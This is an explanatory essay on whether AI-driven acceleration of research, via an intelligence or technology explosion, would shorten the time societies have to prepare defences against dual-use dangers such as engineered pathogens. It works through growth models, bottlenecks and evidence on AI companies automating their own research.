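# How AI-accelerated technological progress could shorten the time to prepare for dangerous technologies

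## The argument and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the work in scientific research, and the companies that build them are trying to make them do much more. Faster research would bring new medicines and materials sooner. It could also bring new weapons sooner, because biology, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and some other fields produce knowledge that people can use to kill as well as to heal. Societies protect themselves against such weapons with laws, vaccines, stockpiles, inspections and treaties, many of which take years to put in place. If AI speeds up the development of weapons but these protections take about as long as before, societies will have less time to prepare.

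A dual-use technology is one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a vaccine developer can use gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, and so could somebody building a pathogen. Lead time is the time between starting a preparation and having it in place. For a stockpile of protective suits, it runs from the decision to pay for them to the day they are in the warehouse.

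An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, so that years of advances take months or less. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the speed of technological progress in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a technology explosion could fit a hundred years of progress into ten. They expect it to come from abundant research effort, which an intelligence explosion could supply. Research effort is the total thinking that humans and AI put into research, measured in equivalent human researchers. More of it may not be enough to produce vaccines, reactors or weapons, since research needs other things besides thinking.

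### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI speeds up research.
2. Some of the results of that research are dangerous.
3. Preparation against the dangers speeds up less than the research does.
4. So the time to prepare shrinks.

Premise 1 is a forecast based partly on economists' models of how research output responds to more researchers, and partly on records of what AI already does in laboratories and companies. Bottlenecks are a reason to doubt it. These are steps in research or production that more AI labour does not speed up, such as waiting to see how a drug affects patients in a trial. The fullest records so far come from AI companies' own research, which happens mostly on computers and has fewer bottlenecks than most sciences, so they are weak evidence of how much AI could speed up biology.

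Premise 2 can hold even if most research is harmless, as long as a single technology lets someone do enormous damage and someone wants to. MacAskill and Moorhouse list four candidates: engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, nuclear arsenals far larger than today's, and atomically precise manufacturing (APM) at useful scale. APM means building products by guiding reactive molecules into exact atomic positions. Nobody has built a general-purpose APM device, so the evidence for it consists of physical theory, laboratory steps towards it and the example of living cells. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens already exist, and the open questions about them concern scale and access. For pathogens, there is also evidence from experiments on uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to complete a task compared with other available tools.

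The argument depends most on premise 3, and the evidence for it is the historical record of how long vaccines, licences, stockpiles and treaties have taken, and which parts of the delay were avoidable. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced, despite efforts to hurry. They suggest that one possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much technical change would happen in those fifteen days as happens in 150 days now.

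The example also counts against premise 3, because no physical constraint sets the notice period at fifteen days and a legislature could quickly shorten it. The premise is stronger where preparation requires building factories, running trials or teaching large numbers of people. Where preparation depends mainly on rules, the premise describes what happens by default, and governments could change that default.

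The conclusion, step 4, is that there would be less time to prepare. This does not imply that total danger would rise, since the same research that speeds up a weapon might also speed up the cure for some other threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, but they decline to argue that accelerated progress is worse than progress at the usual rate. They claim that it would bring its own problems, mostly because people would struggle to make decisions fast enough.

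### A century in ten years

To illustrate that claim, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the scientific, technical and political history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this version, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb around 200 days later, in early 1927. The real interval, from December 1938 to July 1945, is closer to 240 days when divided by ten, but the difference barely affects the argument. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later.

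The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, lasted thirteen days. In the compressed century it would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who argued against firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine, would have less than an hour to persuade a captain who wrongly believed that war had begun. Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the actual deliberations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

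Taken literally, however, the compressed century is no more dangerous than the real one. If every process in history ran ten times as fast, including the thoughts of everyone in the White House, Kennedy could deliberate as much in twenty minutes as he really could in hours. The same events would happen in the same order, and nobody living through them could tell the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point themselves, so they give a second version of the scenario.

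In the second version, the century from 1925 to 2025 still takes a hundred years and brings the same technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. The missile crisis lasts thirteen days, as it really did, but the president is asleep for most of it. Physicists and engineers somehow deliver their results on the old schedule, while voters, legislators, generals and diplomats have a tenth of the time to understand them, argue about them and act.

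Speeding up technology while people stay the same has the same effect as slowing people down while technology stays the same, because the difficulty depends on the ratio between the two rates. Speeding up everything tenfold would leave that ratio unchanged, but speeding up technology threefold, with no change in how fast parliaments legislate or factories can expand, would make it three times worse. The argument therefore needs premise 3, because premises 1 and 2 alone describe a history that moves faster but is just as likely to go wrong.

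Research would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields where reasoning and simulation can accomplish a lot, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as high-energy physics and drug development. Drug development is one way societies defend against disease, so differences in speed between fields could matter as much as the difference in speed between technology and politics.

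The thought experiment illustrates what a tenfold acceleration would mean, but it gives no reason to expect one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, based on a model of how research speed responds to research effort. The second version of the thought experiment also assumes that people get no help from AI. A government with very capable AI advisers might get through far more in its hour and forty minutes than a government without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers could help significantly, but they think the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions would still slow decisions. They add that some dangers could arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to deal with them. Writers on regulation have long described a smaller version of this lag, called the "pacing problem", in which digital technologies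 develop faster than the laws and norms meant to govern them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry that societies learn too late how to handle a technology is decades older than the present debate about AI. Its best-known form is the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this later difficulty to the groups that gather around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

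Collingridge's dilemma would arise even for a technology that took fifty years to spread, but the remedies he proposed bear on premise 3. Genus and Stirling point out that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including these remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring systems of many small units to a few very large ones, choosing technologies whose performance is not sensitive to error, and above all making decisions that people can correct later. Correction takes time, because someone has to notice the error and act on it, and it requires a society that survives the error. His remedies are therefore harder to apply to a fast-moving technology, and the most important one fails for a technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe at its first misuse.

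The engineer K. Eric Drexler added pace to the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced many readers to building things molecule by molecule. Its chapter "Engines of Destruction" covers the dangers. According to a reviewer for Foresight International, Drexler held that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive people forward, and that a fatal error becomes more likely as the pace quickens. He thought nobody could slow the pace, so he called for more foresight to steer technology. Much of the current literature follows a similar line of argument, although some writers are less sure that slowing down is impossible.

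Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the theme for a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He particularly feared that knowledge alone would enable small groups to cause mass destruction, because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no large facilities or rare materials. He also thought the world was making another late start. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began "roughly 15 years too late", he wrote (quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*). By that reckoning, talks about controlling the bomb should have started around 1942, when the Manhattan Project began work on building it.

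In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered microscopic self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. Such a machine seemed to him considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so he inferred that there would probably be a "period of vulnerability" in between, during which the technology must not reach the wrong hands. If both projects start together and proceed at similar rates, the easier one finishes first.

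On biology he was more guarded. Genetic medicine would bring better vaccines, he wrote, but there was no guarantee that defence would always keep pace with offence. His example was a mousepox virus that Australian researchers had modified in the hope of controlling mouse populations. It unexpectedly killed all the unvaccinated mice, and half of the vaccinated ones too. Bostrom also had a warning for anyone who, like Drexler, put their hopes in foresight: people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. (He later recast the general worry as an urn from which humanity keeps drawing inventions.)

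### The argument in 2026

The recent papers add a specific cause of the acceleration to the accounts of Drexler, Joy and Bostrom, namely AI that does research. In September 2026, twenty-two authors made a version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies now automating their own research. The paper calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and in places mixed, but asks governments to prepare for the possibility. It argues that an intelligence explosion could bring forward the dangers of advanced AI and of the technologies AI helps to create, including biological and cyber attacks. That would leave less time to avoid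 those dangers, for example by agreeing to slow or forgo certain technologies, and less time to adapt to them.

Chan and colleagues think the loss of time would be worst where AI speeds up a threat more than it speeds up the countermeasure. Computer security may escape this, because attack and defence are both largely digital and could both move at the speed of AI. Biology may be more exposed, because even if AI helps to design both viruses and vaccines, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. This is the most concrete example of premise 3, because the slow part of preparation is physical work, where changing a rule would help least.

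In the same paper, Chan and colleagues raise a serious reservation about premise 1. Even AI that surpassed people at thinking in general might not accelerate technological progress significantly, because experiments take time to run, specialised materials need supply chains, and developers have to comply with regulation. In the terms set out above, there could be an intelligence explosion without a technology explosion. AI might also become superhuman in a few narrow areas long before it did so in all areas, which would give societies longer to respond.

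MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the point about experiments by arguing that the overall rate of progress is an average, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine made none. That may well be right about the average, but the time left to prepare for a given danger depends on the field the danger comes from. A century of progress confined to mathematics and software might barely change the date of the first engineered pandemic. Slow overall progress would offer little reassurance if the missing step towards some weapon were a design problem that AI could solve without a laboratory.

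## How AI labour could speed up research

Economists relate the pace of technological progress to the amount of research behind it with a formula known as an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse put AI research effort into this formula to reach their forecast of a century of progress in ten years. Its simplest form is:

growth of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The two exponents stand for different kinds of diminishing returns.

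The first, λ, reflects how much work researchers duplicate when many work at once. At λ = 1, no work is duplicated, so doubling the effort doubles the speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes λ = 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. The true value is uncertain. The economists Jones and Williams found some evidence that it is above 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people enter research first. Adding more copies of an AI system would not lower their average ability, so λ for AI might be closer to 1.

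The second exponent, β, reflects how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the world's effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. They infer a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75, since duplicated work then accounts for part of the fall in progress per researcher. If λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, each doubling of technology raises the research effort needed to sustain the same growth rate about ninefold.

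If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Human research effort has grown by a little over 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 4%, which gives technological growth of 1.25% a year. They define a "century" of progress as a hundred years of growth at that rate, which multiplies A by about 3.5.

### Where the 600-fold estimate comes from

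Fitting that century into ten years requires growth ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse first suppose that effort jumps overnight by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, which makes progress ten times as fast. Progress would soon slow again, because researchers would also be using up the easy ideas ten times as fast. To keep up the pace, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by roughly 620, which MacAskill and Moorhouse give as "600 or more".

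Assuming that effort jumps overnight simplifies the maths. If effort grew steadily instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse say, it would have to grow by around 100% a year, which compounds to about a thousandfold over the decade. An exact solution gives a higher figure. In an ordinary century, A^β rises by a factor of e^(4λ). If effort instead grows from today's level at a continuous rate g, and ends the decade F times larger, A^β rises by a factor of 1 + 0.04 × (F^λ − 1)/g. The required F is the value that makes these two factors equal. It doesn't depend on β, because a higher β reduces the growth in A in both the ordinary century and the compressed one alike.

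The table gives the results for three values of λ. Its last column shows the solution to the same equation for a ten-million-fold (10^7) increase in effort, the figure in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection.

| λ | Effort needed with an overnight jump | Effort needed with steady growth from today | Progress in a decade if effort rises 10^7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290-fold | 915-fold | 310 years |
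| 0.75 | 620-fold | 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 2,900-fold | 27,000-fold | 220 years |

With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of λ, steady growth requires effort to reach about 2,700 times today's level, which means growing roughly 120% a year. Doubling effort every year would give about 80 years of progress. Most of the difference from their result seems to come from the method of calculation, since calculating in yearly steps instead of continuously raises the answer to a little over 90 years.

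With steady growth, most of the progress also comes late in the decade. At λ = 0.75, about 22 years' worth comes in the first five years and the other 78 in the last five. Progress would run at only a few times the normal speed for several years, and people might reasonably conclude that the forecast had been wrong.

### What carries the conservative projection

MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection starts at "parity", the point at which AI systems together contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers do. In the conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge the training runs that produce new models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. The computing power available for running models doubles every year, and efficiency gains let the same chips do 2.5 times as much work each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold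 over a decade. (One passage in the paper gives ten-billion-fold, but the figures in its table multiply to ten-million-fold.) MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than three hundred years of progress. The continuous solution gives 280 years, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The margin is wide enough that the forecast would hold even if the growth rates were far too optimistic. They could be, because efficiency gains may depend on ever larger training runs, which the scenario rules out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Using 1.5 instead of 2.5 in the projection cuts the increase in effort from ten million-fold to about 59,000-fold,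 which is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, even at λ = 0.5. With no efficiency gains, the yearly doubling of computing power would produce about 80 years of progress at λ = 0.75.

The forecast depends much more on reaching parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that this was likely within two decades, and their ten-year period starts only once that happens. Once AI systems are good enough, their numbers could grow abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes). In one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of twenty million researchers, about twice as many as exist in the world, though Chan and colleagues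 say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research. If the estimate is even roughly right, the overnight jump in the 620-fold calculation is less artificial than it looks.

The forecast also assumes that AI thinking can replace everything researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.

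A third assumption is that the formula still holds when research effort rises ten-million-fold, although economists fitted it to a world in which effort grew by a few per cent a year. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which growth rises with the logarithm of effort because extra researchers eventually run out of useful work to do in parallel. The same increase in effort then raises growth thirteenfold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, but only by the end of the decade. If effort grew steadily, the decade would bring about 70 years of progress. Even that estimate is generous, because this formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once they include it.

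A large acceleration after parity looks likely under any of these formulas, provided AI can do the work of human researchers. The figure of a century of progress in ten years is less certain, because it depends on how research responds to amounts of effort that nobody has observed.

### The software feedback loop

The conservative scenario does not depend on AI improving AI. If it does, parity could come sooner and growth after it could be much faster. Better AI systems would find better training methods, which would produce still better systems, without any new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. The loop could also die out if each generation of AI researchers improved the next by less. The first might double the performance of the second, for example, and the second might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement. In 2025 they estimated a roughly even chance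 that the loop would produce accelerating progress. Their aggressive scenario assumes that it does, and research effort grows by a factor of 10^14 in the decade after parity.

Chan and colleagues model the loop with the same idea production function, except that A now stands for the quality of AI software and all the research effort comes from AI. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips support twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

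If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates, but r can't stay above 1 forever because computation has physical limits. For technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of λ and β give a ratio of only 0.31, so software progress would accelerate this way only if AI software responded to research far better than technology usually does.

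There is some evidence that it does. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and the average values from the three subfields, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after about seventeen months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

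These estimates are uncertain, however. Their 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which the loop would fizzle out. The seventeen-month calculation also uses an average λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated work would make the pace less than double. With the same average r but a λ of 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the whole economy, the seventeen months become about thirty.

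Chan and colleagues describe other weaknesses in the data. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which could make the estimate too high or too low. The available figures track how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it runs trained models. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Even an r well above 1 would not guarantee acceleration if experiments kept needing more computing power, which is scarce.

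The time each round of improvement takes also limits the speed-up. Taken literally, software quality in the model with r above 1 reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. In each round, an AI system has to design a better system, train it and put it to work, and Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". He shows that reaching infinity would require generation time to shrink towards zero, because if it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of such shrinking in 1985: if computing speed doubled after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

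Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink without limit. He expects progress to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then to continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally to level off. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. His r and Chan and colleagues' r both pass 1 at the point where λ equals β.)

Even if each generation has a minimum length, there may be little time to prepare. As an illustration, if each generation adds the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 passes three million after five generations. That would take fifteen months if each generation took three months, about as long as a large training run can take today. The level would still be finite, but for a legislature trying to respond, the growth would be practically the same as infinite growth.

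The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply r by two other quantities: how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. The loop sustains acceleration only if the product is greater than 1. With full automation, as Chan and colleagues model it, the two added quantities multiply to exactly 1, so only r matters. Their finding that r is above 1 is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the product is currently below 1.

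Cunningham and colleagues apply the test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers at AI companies, they estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that both the data and the model behind it are very uncertain. They also think the gain per point has been rising lately, so it could reach 15% in the near future.

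Crossing it might bring only what they call a "growth spurt", because AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at others. For instance, if a piece of chip-level code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has exhausted the improvements it is good at making, the remaining parts limit further progress. A slower feedback loop could keep acceleration going, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data.

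### How far AI companies have automated their own research

According to the latest figures from Anthropic, AI writes most of the company's approved code but autonomously completes a much smaller share of its research and development. The share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude, its AI model, "leads".

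OpenAI and Google describe how widely their staff use AI but don't quantify how much of the work it does. OpenAI reports that people use AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and that agents that can run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Either description could fit a company where AI drafts a few functions or one where it runs whole projects, so neither can be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

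Claude's share of the work also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if it does some work that nobody would have bothered to give to a person. Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would require, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

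METR, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their systems, estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued to mid-2028, AI could complete projects that take a person several months. In 2025, when the seven-month figure was current, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to complete tasks of up to a month within three to six years. But Ord points out that METR's tasks take people sixteen hours at most, and METR does not claim to measure anything longer. The forecast of months-long projects therefore extends well beyond the range of the tests. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, cannot complete some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers solve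 in hours or days.

AI research has fewer bottlenecks than most sciences and many clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate it and detailed records of their own work to draw on. An AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model improved. Chan and colleagues expect AI to depend more on real-world feedback in biology, where that feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. The same is true of much of chemistry, where researchers have to make a compound before they can test it.

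Cunningham and colleagues' model separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones speed up further AI progress in the model, so AI could become extraordinarily good at improving its own algorithms while its usefulness in other fields grew at an ordinary pace. They acknowledge that this division is a simplification. They expect that a narrow acceleration might also cover mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, and that it could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

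## What would still take time, and which fields would speed up most

Most sciences involve more waiting than AI research does. Suppose a laboratory project takes ten months, and for two of those months everyone waits for cells to grow. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take two months, so AI could make it five times as fast at most. Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law:

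speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Here f is the share of the project's time that AI cannot speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes the rest. As k grows, the speed-up of the whole project approaches a ceiling of 1/f. In the example, f is 20%, so making the rest of the work 10 times as fast makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast raises that only to 4.8. Making the whole project 10 times as fast requires an f of 10% or less, and at exactly 10% the rest of the work would have to take no time.

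In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to the current use of AI in research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The saving is this small because he assumes AI does only those two tasks. A system that also designed the experiments, analysed the data and wrote the paper would cover much more of the project.

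Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how much a field produces. A laboratory with the staff and equipment to run ten projects at once gets ten times the results, but it gets the first one no sooner. Output matters for the forecast of a century of progress in ten years, but the length of a single project matters more for when a particular weapon first exists.

### The slow steps

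Research is hardest to speed up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they will not double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

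In biology, a round of experiments often takes as long as the organism takes to grow. Some bacteria divide every half hour, so researchers can run many rounds in a week. A mouse spends about three weeks in the womb and takes about six more to reach breeding age, so an experiment that follows mice through five generations takes most of a year, no matter how clever its designer is.

Equipment and materials are also scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that extra AI thinking becomes less and less useful if the stock of laboratory equipment and pilot plants stays the same. Operating the equipment also takes knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades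 to restart the factories. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer seems stronger, since trial and error on a chip production line is itself a series of slow experiments.

For new drugs, human trials take up most of the time. OpenAI puts the median clinical development of an innovative drug at 8.3 years, and the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. If AI couldn't shorten any part of clinical development, f, the share of the total time that AI can't reduce, would be between 55% and 69%. Even if all the earlier work were instant, drug development would then be only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. The maximum speedup is probably higher, because some of those 8.3 years are spent recruiting patients and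 preparing documents, and AI could help with both.

Much of the remaining delay comes from institutions. Blekhman notes that finding scientists willing to review a paper now takes months and that revisions can take years. *AI won't fix a broken system*, in The Biologist, cites a former official of the National Institutes of Health who said that scientists in the United States spend roughly 45% of their time on administration. If AI took over all of it, scientists would have 1.8 times as much time for research. They might not keep the whole gain, because funders might ask for even longer grant applications once writing them takes no effort. Applications have already grown from four pages in the 1950s to more than a hundred.

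Governments can shorten regulatory delays, such as the fifteen-day notice period for FDA meetings. Regulation also slows only people who comply with it, and a group secretly building a weapon would not apply for a licence.

AI research also depends on factories, and better hardware usually has to wait for years of construction and manufacturing. This is partly why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, since companies can put a better AI system to work almost immediately.

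### Ways around the slow steps

The share of a project's time spent waiting, f, can fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most informative ones and analysing their results. AI researchers could also reanalyse data collected for other purposes. Suppose the ten-month project spent its two months of waiting on five rounds of growing cells, and a better design needed only one. The waiting would fall from 20% to 4% of the original ten months, and the maximum speed-up would rise from five times to twenty-five times.

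The history of drug development gives some reason for doubt. According to OpenAI, the cost of getting one drug approved has risen from about $5 million in the 1960s to about $2.6 billion now. Over the same decades, DNA sequencing improved a billionfold and combinatorial chemistry, a method for making large numbers of compounds at once, improved 800-fold. But these tools made it cheaper to read genes and produce candidate drugs, and most candidates fail later, in human trials, which are the expensive step. If AI could predict which candidates would work, companies would get more drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before.

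AI can also replace some experiments with prediction. Working out a protein's three-dimensional shape used to take months or years of costly laboratory work. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 supplied predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins virtually overnight in July 2021. The total has since passed 200 million. This is the best evidence that AI can nearly eliminate a slow physical step, but AlphaFold2 learned from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had already determined. Where there is no such collection, somebody has to do the experiments first. Finding a protein's shape is also only one early step in developing a drug.

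Where there is too little data to learn from, researchers can sometimes simulate the physics directly, but there is a limit to how fast a simulation can run. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems, including physical simulations, are "inherently serial". Each step of the calculation needs the result of the step before, so adding chips lets researchers run more simulations at once but does not make any one of them finish sooner.

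Trammell's paper is about how much researchers gain by working in parallel. Adding researchers helps only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

The idea production function in the previous section allows for some duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing and coordinating their work. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Another would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which engineers could use to test many changes at once.

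What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion are unaffected.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

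Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is correct, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experimental logs. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

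There is a little evidence from AI research itself. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. This is the duplication Trammell describes, though it may be due more to the agents of early 2026 than to a lasting limit. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

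Automated laboratories would speed up some of the physical work. A technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot running day and night could finish steps that wait for a technician about four times as fast, and many robots could run experiments in parallel. Cells would still divide at the same rate, so automation helps most where the delay comes from handling samples, as it often does in chemistry, and least where researchers are waiting for an animal to age. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct human technicians at first, with robots replacing them later.

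### Robots that build robots

Automated laboratories still have to be built, and today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI could control robots well enough to mine ore, make parts and assemble more robots, the workforce would grow along with the factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained rise in the speed of industrial growth. It would ease the limits on research by supplying more laboratories, pilot plants and chips.

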